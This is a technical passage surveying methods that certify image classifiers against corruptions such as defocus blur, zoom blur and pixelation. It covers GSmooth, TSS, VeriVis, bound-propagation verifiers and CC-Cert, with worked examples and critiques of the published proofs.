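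| Translation | 56 pixels in each direction | 25% | 15% |

The translation row shows that these differences reveal little about the two proofs. A shift of 56 pixels in both directions moves the image by 79 pixels, which is within the 100-pixel range for which Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet images. The 15% listed for TSS must therefore reflect other conditions, such as a different base network, smoothing strength or number of samples. Only a comparison with the same network and the same random copies could show which method derives larger radii from the same probabilities.

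Korzh and colleagues also certified 20% of images against small changes in translation, blur, brightness and contrast together. They did not compare the methods on blur, brightness or contrast alone, since their aim was to certify combinations. The method does not cover rotation because rotation is not resolvable.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies a related idea to radar images. It generates new views of the object in an image and takes a majority vote over the labels the classifier gives them. With the same number of classifier runs, this was more accurate under attack than randomized smoothing with pixel noise, and it improved accuracy on unaltered images. The results under attack cover only particular attacks, so they are not comparable with the certified figures above.

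## Certifying defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation with a learned simulator

GSmooth (Hao et al., ICML 2022) provides guarantees for defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, which TSS does not cover. It replaces each corruption with a surrogate network, a neural network trained to imitate it. The proof applies to the surrogate network, and a correction for its errors is supposed to extend the guarantee to the real corruption.

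### Why these corruptions are not resolvable

Defocus blur is not resolvable, since blurring with two discs in a row does not equal blurring once with a single larger disc.

The same is true of zoom blur. A simple version averages the picture $x$ (counted twice, as in the standard code) with a copy $Z(x)$ enlarged by 10%. Applying it once and then twice gives

$$c(x)=\frac{2x+Z(x)}{3},\qquad c(c(x))=\frac{4x+4Z(x)+Z(Z(x))}{9}.$$

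In the second result, the copy enlarged by 10% has four times the weight of the copy enlarged by 21%. A single zoom blur gives all its enlarged copies the same weight, so no single zoom blur can produce this picture.

Pixelating an image twice can give a result that no single pixelation gives. For example, shrinking a row of six pixels with the values 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0 to three pixels and enlarging it again gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0. Shrinking that row to two pixels and enlarging it gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Shrinking the original row directly to two pixels and enlarging it leaves it unchanged, and no other reduced width gives the values 0.5 and 0.1 either. Pixelation also violates the smoothness condition in the definition of a resolvable transformation. The reduced width is a whole number, so the image stays the same over a range of shrinking factors and then changes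 abruptly.

### From a surrogate network to a certified radius

The surrogate network has the form

$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big).$$

$F_2$ converts the image $x$ into a list of numbers, and $F_1$ converts the severity $\theta$ into a list of the same length. $H$ turns the sum of the two lists into a corrupted image. Hao and colleagues used a few simple layers for $F_1$ and $F_2$, and made $H$ a U-Net, an architecture that converts one image into another. They trained the surrogate on randomly corrupted images to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and the real corrupted image.

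To certify a photograph of a fire engine, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Train the surrogate network on the real corruption at many severities.
2. Train the base classifier on images altered by the corruption and by the noise described in the next step.
3. Draw many random severities $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. For each, also draw a list $\theta'$ of random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, one for every inner value. Run the base classifier on the pictures $H(F_1(\theta)+\theta'+F_2(x))$.
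4. From the results, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of "fire engine" and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up.
5. Search the range of severities for the coefficient $M^*$, which measures how far a corruption of the photograph can shift the random quantities in step 3.
6. Calculate the radius
$$R=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M^*}.$$
7. Reduce the radius to allow for errors of the surrogate network.

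The finished classifier includes the surrogate and applies it repeatedly to every photograph it receives. The random pictures in step 3 don't have to look like real blur or pixelation, because they are part of the defence. The surrogate has to imitate the real corruption accurately only when it produces the corrupted photograph that the guarantee covers.

The second noise, $\theta'$, is the main new idea. Suppose the incoming photograph, $y_\xi$, is already corrupted with severity $\xi$. Its inner values, $F_2(y_\xi)$, differ from those of the clean photograph. In the practical version of GSmooth, $F_1(\theta)=A_1\theta+b_1$, so the random severities move the inner values along one fixed direction, $A_1$. If the incoming corruption moved them by exactly $A_1\xi$, it would add $\xi$ to the random severity, as Gaussian blur does in TSS. For a non-resolvable corruption, part of the movement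 is in other directions. Random severities cannot produce this residual, but $\theta'$ can, because it moves every inner value independently.

The largest residual per unit of severity is

$$r=\max_{\xi}\left\lVert\frac{\partial F_2(y_\xi)}{\partial\xi}-A_1\right\rVert_2 .$$

A corruption of severity $\xi$ therefore acts like a shift of $\xi/\sigma_1$ standard deviations in the random severity and at most $r\xi/\sigma_2$ standard deviations in the inner noise. These shifts are at right angles, so their combined length is at most $M^*\xi$, where

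$$M^*=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{r^2}{\sigma_2^2}} .$$

The standard argument for Gaussian smoothing then gives the radius in step 6. Hao and colleagues derive the same formula with a longer proof. They treat the inner noise as extra corruption parameters and pad the image with zeros so that it has as many entries as the parameter list. This makes a matrix in the proof invertible, which lets them bound how fast the smoothed classifier's probabilities change with severity.

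Suppose $\sigma_1=0.5$, $\sigma_2=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Without a residual, $M^*$ is 2 and the radius is about 0.64. With $r=0.2$, both terms under the square root equal 4, so $M^*$ is about 2.83 and the radius falls to 0.45. The next table extends the example to other residuals and to stronger inner noise.

| Residual $r$ | Radius with $\sigma_2=0.1$ | Radius with $\sigma_2=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
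| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

In the comparison, which fixes $p_A$ at 0.9, stronger noise helps most when the residual is large. In practice, though, stronger noise lowers $p_A$ because it makes the images harder to recognise.

The last step allows for the surrogate's errors. If its output always lies within an ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of the real corrupted picture, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, Hao and colleagues' theorem states that the radius for the real corruption satisfies

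$$R_r>R\,(1-A\varepsilon).$$

The constant $A$ depends on how steeply parts of the surrogate respond to their inputs, and not on the base classifier.

### What GSmooth certifies

Hao and colleagues tested GSmooth on three collections of small images. The table gives certified accuracy, with Gaussian blur and rotational blur for comparison.

| Corruption | Range of the parameter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
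|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | below 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | below 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | below 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Rotational blur | below 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Gaussian blur | below 6 (MNIST) or 4 (CIFAR) | 91.0% | 67.4% | 22.1% |

The paper gives no units for the first three ranges. The limit for defocus blur is probably a disc radius of 5 pixels, which would blur a 32-pixel picture very heavily and is more than three times the radius at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C. The limit for zoom blur is probably a magnification of 1.5, compared with 1.25 at severity 5, and the limit for pixelation is probably shrinking the picture to half its width, compared with 65%. If these readings are right, all three guarantees cover stronger corruptions than the benchmark does.

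Guarantees for these corruptions are possible, but they are weak outside MNIST. For three in four CIFAR-10 images, the correct label is not guaranteed over the full range of defocus blur. Hao and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifiers, so it is unclear how many of those images the classifier mislabels even without added corruption. A better proof would hardly raise this certified accuracy, which was only half a point below accuracy under their own attack.

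Hao and colleagues write that certified accuracy is lower for non-resolvable corruptions, such as these blurs and pixelation, because they are more difficult than resolvable ones. The CIFAR-10 results fit this claim, but on CIFAR-100 pixelation has a higher certified accuracy than Gaussian blur. The ranges are too different to infer much from either comparison about which corruption is harder in itself.

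None of the experiments used ImageNet. Hao and colleagues describe the method as scalable, and the formula does not limit the image size, but larger images need a larger surrogate and many more inner noise values. Each random copy of a 32×32 image with three colour channels already requires 3,072 inner noise values.

### How much noise to add

To see how the two kinds of noise affect the result, Hao and colleagues varied both for rotational blur. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

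| | $\sigma_2=0.05$ | $\sigma_2=0.10$ | $\sigma_2=0.15$ | $\sigma_2=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_1=0.1$ | 44.3% | 46.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| $\sigma_1=0.25$ | 45.7% | 47.1% | 38.3% | 18.9% |
| $\sigma_1=0.5$ | 46.5% | 48.4% | 38.8% | 18.3% |
| $\sigma_1=0.75$ | 42.1% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 17.0% |

The inner noise $\sigma_2$ affects accuracy far more than the random severity $\sigma_1$. With $\sigma_1=0.5$, raising $\sigma_2$ from 0.10 to 0.25 lowers accuracy by 30 points, while no change of $\sigma_1$ in the table changes it by more than 4.4 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between a smaller $M^*$ and lower clean accuracy. The steep fall at $\sigma_2=0.25$ suggests that the base classifier could no longer recognise many of the noisy pictures, since a smaller $M^*$ alone would have enlarged the radii.

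The best figure in this table, 48.4%, is almost nine points higher than the 39.7% in the main results for the same corruption and dataset. The paper doesn't explain the difference. None of the 16 entries equals 39.7%, and the paper doesn't give a range of severities for the noise-level experiment. A smaller range would raise certified accuracy, as would an easier selection of test images or a better-trained base classifier. On CIFAR-100, however, the best result of 27.2% matches the main table, which suggests that both CIFAR-100 experiments used the same range.

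The two CIFAR-10 figures cannot both be for the same classifier over the same range. The classifier in the main results had 45.0% accuracy under attack, and its certified accuracy on the same images cannot be higher than that. If the range and images were the same, the main table understates what GSmooth can do with better noise levels. Until that is clear, 39.7% is the figure to cite, because only the main table states its range.

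Hao and colleagues also compared noise distributions for zoom blur. The results depended on the dataset, but on average uniform noise was better for certifying small ranges and exponential noise for large ones. This partly agrees with the results for Gaussian blur in TSS, where exponential noise gave the largest average radius.

Hao and colleagues also compared adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the inner values of the zoom-blur surrogate with adding the same noise to the pixels of the same CIFAR-10 images. Both made the pictures very unclear, but they report that the inner noise preserved overall shapes better. This would be an advantage over TSS's treatment of rotation, which relies on pixel noise. However, the evidence is only a visual comparison, and noise of 0.2 may disturb the inner values much more or less than the pixels, depending on the scale of the inner values.

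### Weak points in the guarantee

The objections below come from an analysis of the published proof, not from an experiment in which a GSmooth certificate failed.

If a search misses the largest residual, the coefficient $M^*$ will be too small and the radius too large. Hao and colleagues say that, for corruptions with few parameters, they can find the maximum by interpolating over the range of severities. But the residual could be larger between the tested severities. TSS has the same problem with rotation, so it adds a bound on how much can change between neighbouring grid points. GSmooth would need a comparable bound on how fast the residual changes, but the paper does not give one. The evaluator also has to repeat the search for every image, because the corrupted picture $y_\xi$ depends on the original photograph.

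At each severity, the evaluator also needs the norm of a matrix of derivatives. The paper's appendix finds it with an iterative search that maximises a length over all directions. This problem isn't convex, contrary to what the appendix says, but standard iterative methods usually solve it well. Stopping the iteration early gives a norm that is too small, which again enlarges the radius. With a single severity parameter, the matrix has only one column, so the evaluator can calculate its norm directly.

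The paper's more general theorem, which allows $F_1$ to be nonlinear, also has a flaw in its proof. The proof replaces a factor that varies with the random severity with its largest value and moves it outside an average. This is not valid in general, because the factor's direction can vary as well as its size. The factor is constant when $F_1$ is linear, so the flaw does not affect the practical version.

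The published theorem that corrects for surrogate errors assumes that the surrogate and the real corruption produce similar pictures, but its proof compares how fast the smoothed classifier's output changes with severity in the two cases. Similar pictures don't guarantee similar rates of change. For example, the functions $0$ and $0.01\sin(1000s)$ never differ by more than 0.01, yet the slope of the second reaches 10. The correction would also need the surrogate to match the real corruption's rate of change.

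The following correction needs only similar pictures. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which $F_2$ can magnify the difference between two images. An error of $\varepsilon$ in a picture moves its inner values by at most $L\varepsilon$, or $L\varepsilon/\sigma_2$ standard deviations of the inner noise. The error can occur twice, once at the corrupted photograph and once at severity zero, where the surrogate may not reproduce the clean photograph exactly. The radius for the real corruption is then at least

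$$R_r\ge R-\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\sigma_2M^*}.$$

This correction subtracts a fixed amount from the radius instead of a percentage, so an image with a small radius can lose its guarantee completely. The published formula always keeps part of the radius when $A\varepsilon$ is below 1.

The amount can be large. If $L=1$ in the earlier example with a radius of 0.45, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.064 reduces the radius to zero. On a CIFAR-10 image, that $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a typical error of only 0.3 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value. This is a worst case, and the true $L$ may be much smaller than 1. Readers need the surrogate's error and the constants in the correction to calculate its size, but Hao and colleagues report neither $\varepsilon$ nor $A$.

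Pixelation is also hard for the surrogate to match because the real picture jumps each time the reduced width changes, while a surrogate built from ordinary network layers changes its output continuously with severity. If the pictures on either side of a jump are a distance $D$ apart, the surrogate's output at the jump must be at least $D/2$ from one of them. In the six-pixel row above, going from three pixels to two changes the values by an ℓ2 distance of 0.42, so the error there is at least 0.21. A whole image has many such rows, so its error can be larger. The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing one severity for each reduced width and requiring the surrogate to be accurate only at those severities, since all other severities produce the same pictures.

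The correction requires the surrogate network's error to stay within $\varepsilon$ at every severity in the range. Tests usually measure this error on a sample of images and severities, and training minimises an average error, which can be small even if the network gets a few images badly wrong. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) distinguishes distributional guarantees, which rely on statistical error bounds, from individual guarantees for a given image. An error measured on a sample can support only a distributional guarantee. If an evaluator finds the largest error over all severities for each of 10,000 random images, and none exceeds $\varepsilon$, then with 99.9% confidence fewer than 0.07% of such images exceed it. Any that do may have wrong certificates.

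Hao and colleagues write that the effect of the surrogate's error on the certified bound can be ignored in practice, and that their certified accuracies already include the correction for it and refer to the real corruptions. They also point out that accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy. A sound guarantee would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that the guarantee is sound, because an attack can miss failures. Without the values of $A$ and $\varepsilon$, readers can't check from the paper how much the correction reduced each radius.

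An evaluator who has the clean photograph can test the guarantee more directly, because the smoothed classifier depends on a corrupted picture $y$ only through $F_2(y)$. The evaluator applies the real corruption, calculates $d=F_2(y)-F_2(x)$, and looks for a number $a$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\lVert d-A_1a\rVert_2^2}{\sigma_2^2}}<\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

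If such a number exists, the label is safe for that picture, up to the sampling error in $p_A$ and $p_B$. This guarantee no longer depends on the surrogate's accuracy or the search for $M^*$. Each calculation covers only one severity, so certifying a continuous range still requires a bound on what happens between the tested severities.

### Whether other methods could certify the same corruptions

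Hao and colleagues write that only their method achieved a certified accuracy above zero on rotational blur, defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation. This is true of the results in their comparison, but the abstract's claim that such certification is "not achievable by the alternative baselines" is too strong.

Li and colleagues had already noted that TSS's approach to rotation extends to any transformation whose pixel values change continuously with its parameter, or with finitely many jumps. All three corruptions meet this condition. However, Li and colleagues derived the necessary bounds only for rotation and scaling, so certifying blur or pixelation this way would still require deriving bounds for them.

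Some evidence suggests that this route could compete with GSmooth. Hao and colleagues ran both methods on rotation and scaling, the two transformations for which Li and colleagues had derived bounds, and TSS did slightly better on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, TSS certified 70.6% of images for rotations of up to 10° and 58.8% for scaling, while GSmooth certified 65.6% and 54.3%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate bound for rotation in TSS may be the reason. A similarly careful bound for zoom blur might give TSS the advantage there too, but the effect of pixel noise on blurred pictures could instead favor GSmooth.

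Pixelation and the standard defocus blur can be certified much more simply, by checking every possible picture. Shrinking a 32-pixel-wide picture to any width down to half its size produces at most 17 different pictures. The defocus disc changes only when its edge reaches another pixel centre, so radii from 0 to just under 5 give only 13 discs, and therefore 13 blurred pictures if the filter that softens the disc's edge stays fixed. An evaluator can run an ordinary network on all these pictures and know for certain whether its label ever changes, without a surrogate or any noise. Li and colleagues mention the same brute-force option for translation, which also has a limited number of outcomes.

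GSmooth is therefore most useful for corruptions that vary continuously and have no convenient formula. For the standard versions of pixelation and defocus blur on small images, the surrogate adds errors and computing time to a problem with a finite number of cases. A guarantee for a finite list of software-generated discs does not cover a real lens, whose blur can vary continuously. GSmooth's guarantee doesn't either, because the surrogate learns from the same software.

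### Later comparisons and criticism

General Lipschitz, a later method by Korzh and colleagues, handles only resolvable transformations, so it does not replace GSmooth for these three corruptions. A revised version of their paper compares methods on single transformations and reports certified accuracy on ImageNet on a scale from 0 to 1. The column labelled "GS" appears to refer to GSmooth.

| Transformation | General Lipschitz | TSS | "GS" |
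|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The zero for Gaussian blur is hard to reconcile with the 67.4% that Hao and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, since Gaussian blur is one of the easy cases in the theory. The zero may be due more to the chosen noise distribution or the range in this comparison than to a limit of the method. The other two rows suggest that GSmooth can work on photographs of ordinary size when the transformation is resolvable. They don't test whether a surrogate network could imitate defocus blur accurately enough at that size.

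*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic guarantees against pixel changes, makes a more general criticism of randomized smoothing. It argues that the probability of a wrong certificate, though typically below 0.1%, is still too high for security-critical uses. It adds that reducing this probability requires many more noisy copies, and that certification already takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image.

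The amount of computation is a serious problem for GSmooth, because every copy passes through the surrogate's U-Net as well as the classifier. The objection about reducing the error probability is weaker. If all $N$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/N}$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error probability. Lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million while keeping the same bound only requires twice as many copies. When some copies disagree, the increase is slightly larger. More copies don't reduce the surrogate's error or find a residual that the search for $M^*$ missed, and the 0.1% error probability doesn't account for either problem.

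## Other ways to obtain a guarantee against corruptions

TSS and GSmooth certify a classifier that combines its predictions on many randomly altered copies of an image by majority vote, which makes every prediction slow. Most of the methods below can certify an ordinary network without modifying it. They check every image that a corruption can produce, calculate bounds over a range of severities, learn the range from examples, or guarantee only that nearly all severities are harmless.

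### Checking every possible image

Pixelation can turn a CIFAR-10 image into only 17 possible pictures because the YAMLE code rounds the width to a whole number of pixels, here from 16 to 32. This count comes from arithmetic, not from a published experiment. Code that rounds to the nearest whole number would produce the same 17 pictures at slightly different pixelation factors. A different resizing filter would produce other pictures, which the guarantee would not cover.

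Checking the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes 170,000 network runs, fewer than TSS uses to certify two images. The result is exact, so certified accuracy equals worst-case accuracy. An ImageNet-C picture has 169 versions to check if it is shrunk to no less than a quarter of its width, which is the limit at severity 5.

JPEG compression is just as easy to enumerate because its quality setting is a whole number. Zoom blur has a finite number of versions only if the step between magnifications is fixed. With the CIFAR-10-C step of 0.01, magnifications up to 1.25 give 26 pictures. Noise and fog cannot be enumerated this way because they depend on random draws as well as severity.

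*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool built on the same principle. For each transformation, it lists "critical" parameter values $c_1<\dots<c_n$, chosen so that any value between two neighbours gives the same picture as one of them. The list is short for brightness, because stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and long for rotation, because each pixel moves to a new position at its own set of angles. The table gives the number of critical values for images 224 pixels wide and the average time to check one image on VGG-19.

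| Transformation | Range | Pictures to check | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blur | squares 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 1.4 s |
| Brightness | ±100 of 255 steps | 200 | 5 s |
| Contrast | 50% to 200% | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Rotation | ±2° | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Shear | ±1% in each direction | 250,000 | 1,864 s |

The count for rotation assumes that every pixel moves to the nearest whole position. Most current software interpolates instead and would produce different pictures. Combining transformations multiplies the counts, so average blur, brightness and shifts of up to ten pixels together give 9 × 200 × 400 = 720,000 pictures. Unlike TSS, VeriVis can handle clipping at full brightness without difficulty because it works with finished pictures.

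Pei and colleagues ran four of the quicker checks on MobileNet, a compact network with 70.7% clean accuracy, using 100,000 ImageNet test images. The label never changed for 28.5% of images under median smoothing, 34.6% under erosion, 31.0% under dilation and 32.8% under reflection. Erosion replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, and dilation uses the brightest. The check compares each label with the network's label for the clean image, so these figures can include images that the network consistently misclassifies, and certified accuracy may be lower. A better proof could not raise the figures, because the label did change for every other image.

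Enumeration also shows which corruption settings cause errors. For one picture, nearly every blur wider than 6 pixels caused an error, whereas the harmful brightness values followed no obvious pattern. An evaluator who tests only a few brightness levels could easily miss the harmful ones.

### Calculating bounds for a continuous range of blurs

Average blur in VeriVis changes only in whole pixels. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the strength vary continuously. They start from the kernel $E$ that leaves an image unchanged and move gradually to a blur kernel $P$:

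$$K(z)=(1-z)E+zP,\qquad 0\le z\le 1.$$

For a diagonal motion blur three pixels long, the weight of the centre pixel falls from 1 to 1/3 as $z$ increases, and the weights of two corner pixels rise from 0 to 1/3. Convolution is linear, so the corrupted picture is

$$x*K(z)=(1-z)\,x+z\,(x*P).$$

As $z$ varies, the picture moves in a straight line from the sharp version to the blurred one. Brückner and Lomuscio add a layer that calculates this picture from $z$ and feeds it to the network. The combined network takes only the number $z$ as input, and a verifier has to show that this network predicts the correct class for every value of $z$ in the range.

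The verifier cannot try every $z$, so it passes bounds through the layers. Each unit in a typical network forms a weighted sum $a$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,a)$. The weighted sums are easy to bound. The maximum is also easy if $a$ keeps the same sign over the whole range, since the output is then exactly $a$ or exactly 0. If $a$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the verifier encloses the output between two straight lines:

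$$0\;\le\;\max(0,a)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

The gap between the lines adds slack, which can grow from layer to layer. After the last layer, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class. If all these bounds are positive, it certifies the image.

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the range. In an invented network with one such unit, let the lead of "fire engine" over "tow truck" be

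$$0.5-0.8z+0.8\max(0,\,2z-1).$$

The lead never falls below 0.1, but the first attempt fails because replacing the maximum with its lower bound of 0 gives a lead of −0.3 at $z=1$. Splitting at $z=0.5$ solves this because the maximum is exactly 0 in the lower half and $2z-1$ in the upper half. The verifier then computes a lead of at least 0.1 in both halves.

Splitting works well here because only one number needs to be split. An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed lets every pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. This covers every blur kernel of a given size, but also a huge number of images that no blur produces. When Brückner and Lomuscio reran it on four sets of networks, it certified no images, even with 3 × 3 kernels.

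Their own method worked on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. For the ResNet-18, they used 50 CIFAR-10 images that it labelled correctly when clean, and the table shows how many they certified. For motion blur, the table gives the lowest and highest counts over four directions.

| Kernel size | Box blur, $z$ up to 0.4 | Box blur, $z$ up to 1 | Motion blur, $z$ up to 1 | Sharpening, $z$ up to 1 |
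|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 45 | 32 | 35–42 | 46 |
| 5 × 5 | 42 | 22 | 23–34 | 43 |
| 7 × 7 | 42 | 14 | 19–24 | 40 |
| 9 × 9 | 43 | 10 | 17–21 | 40 |

The verifier found a concrete failure for every image it did not certify, and no check ran out of time, so the counts are exact for these 50 images. A count of 32 means that 64% of correctly labelled images were certified, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because the sample is small. Certified accuracy on the full test set would be lower because the network also mislabels some clean images.

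The first row relates directly to defocus blur at severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C. The nine pixels of the defocus disc form a square, so this corruption is the same as the 3 × 3 box blur, except possibly at the image border. The 32 images are certified for the box blur and for every mixture of it with the sharp image.

Those mixtures are a weak point of the method because they do not look like a real blur of medium strength. With a 9 × 9 kernel and $z=0.4$, the picture is 60% sharp photograph and 40% heavily blurred copy, so its edges remain visible through a haze. The certified range for the 9 × 9 kernel also does not include the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 box blur, so each needs its own check.

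Shorter lines would help. For defocus blur, an evaluator could certify the line from each disc to the next larger one. For zoom blur, the evaluator could certify the line from each picture in the sequence to the next, which gradually adds one more enlarged copy, much as a longer exposure would. About 25 such lines would cover magnifications up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10. The same verifier could in principle handle both kinds of line, but Brückner and Lomuscio tested neither disc-shaped blur nor zoom blur.

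Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025) extend deterministic verification to image changes described in terms of frequency, and develop training methods for it, in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. Blur fits this description well because it weakens each frequency by a known factor.

### Learning the range of corruptions from examples

Some corruptions have no convenient formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, need only pairs of pictures, one clean and one corrupted. They use the pairs to train a generator $g$, a network that turns a clean picture $x$ and a list of numbers $u$ into a corrupted picture. The perturbation set contains everything the generator produces while the list stays within a chosen length:

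$$S(x)=\{\,g(u,x) : \lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, the encoder receives the clean and corrupted pictures and summarises the corruption as a range of likely lists of numbers. The decoder, which later serves as $g$, rebuilds the corrupted picture from the clean one and a list drawn from that range. The prior network predicts the centre and spread of these lists from the clean picture alone. Training penalises poor reconstructions and differences between the encoder's and prior network's predictions, which keeps the lists for real corruptions close together. The length of $u$ is its distance from the prior network's centre, in units of the spread.

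Wong and Kolter trained a generator on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5. They excluded the noise corruptions but included defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation. They then trained classifiers with and without the generator and attacked them by searching for the most harmful $u$.

| Training of the classifier | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack, $\varepsilon=3.9$ | Under attack, $\varepsilon=10.2$ |
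|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random pictures from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On attacks found with the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The generator clearly helped, but the paper's text overstates the gain. It compares 66% with the generator at $\varepsilon=3.9$ to 17.8% for training on the corrupted pictures at $\varepsilon=10.2$. With $\varepsilon=3.9$ for both, the figures are 66.1% and 37.2%.

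Wong and Kolter obtain a guarantee by applying randomized smoothing to $u$ instead of the pixels. This gives a radius for $u$ around a known clean picture. In ordinary use, a camera may produce only a blurred photograph, without the clean picture or $u$, so it is not obvious how to run the same smoothed classifier there.

A guarantee of this kind covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include every real corruption. Wong and Kolter measure this gap by finding the picture in $S(x)$ closest to each real corrupted picture. The average error on CIFAR-10 was 0.005. If this is a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by 0.07, or 18 of 255 brightness steps, and the ℓ2 distance is about 3.9, roughly eight times the customary adversarial budget of 0.5. Even if the two pictures look alike, a classifier that is right on the generated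 one can still be wrong on the real one.

The largest radius tested, 10.2, is the 75th percentile of the encodings, so it also leaves out a quarter of the corrupted pictures. The generator was trained only on severity 5 and is not guaranteed to reproduce milder levels. Wong and Kolter prove that the error approaches zero as training approaches its theoretical optimum, but they note that such networks may be unable to reach that optimum in practice.

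The approach is most attractive when the pairs are real photographs. Wong and Kolter also learned changes in lighting from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No standard corruption formula describes how shadows and reflections move between these photographs.

A verifier can also handle the generator and classifier together, without smoothing. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) joins the two into one network whose input is the list $u$, and checks whether the label is correct for every list within the radius. The guarantee applies to the original classifier, which does not need $u$ as an input. The verifier passes bounds through both networks as before. The generator may contain smooth S-shaped functions, which need their own approximations. The method tightens these approximations when a suspected failure turns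 out not to be real.

The networks have to be small. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a framework of this kind and states that the framework certifies larger perturbation sets than earlier techniques but cannot handle popular architectures such as ResNet. It also proposes that people inspect the generated pictures and the failures, because a proof cannot show that the generator matches reality. As an example of the scale, a test problem in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) joins a generator to an MNIST classifier. The learned change is shear, which is not one of the 15 standard corruptions.

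### Guaranteeing that nearly all severities are harmless

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek et al., 2021) bounds the probability that a randomly chosen severity changes the label. This is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the classifier calls the fire engine a tow truck only at blur radii between 6.69 and 6.71 pixels. A radius drawn evenly from 0 to 8 has a 0.25% chance of falling in this range, so the label stays correct with more than 99% probability even though a failure exists. The probability also depends on how the radius is drawn, so this figure would be far too optimistic for a camera whose blur radius is usually about 6.7 pixels.

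The method compares the network's class probabilities on the clean and corrupted pictures. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class probability, and let $d$ be half the lead of the top class on the clean picture. The label cannot change while $Z<d$, because the top class loses less than $d$ and every other class gains less than $d$. For any positive number $t$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Z\ge d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}}.$$

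Pautov and colleagues estimate the right-hand side from 200 random copies of the image and choose the $t$ that makes it smallest. They repeat this 30 times, keep the largest result and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. An image counts as certified if the classifier labels the clean image correctly and the final bound is below a chosen threshold.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on altered images. The third column is clean accuracy on the whole test set. The other results use 500 images. In the fourth column, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every point of a grid of severities.

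| Corruption | Range | Clean | Right on the whole grid | Failure probability below $10^{-4}$ | Below $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | variance up to 9 | 81.1% | 60.4% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 88.7% | 65.0% | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| Contrast | ±40% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 74.2% | 67.0% |

A weaker guarantee does not necessarily cover more images. TSS certified 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images against every brightness change in the same nominal range, though for a smoothed classifier and without clipping.

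The threshold of $10^{-10}$ is questionable because it rests on only 6,000 copies per image. The supporting theorem assumes that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean. If a classifier fails completely at one severity in 100,000 and does not react to the others, the standard deviation is up to about 300 times the mean. However, there is a 94% chance that the 6,000 copies miss every failure. If all are missed, every measured $Z$ is 0 and the calculated bound is practically zero, although the true failure probability is $10^{-5}$.

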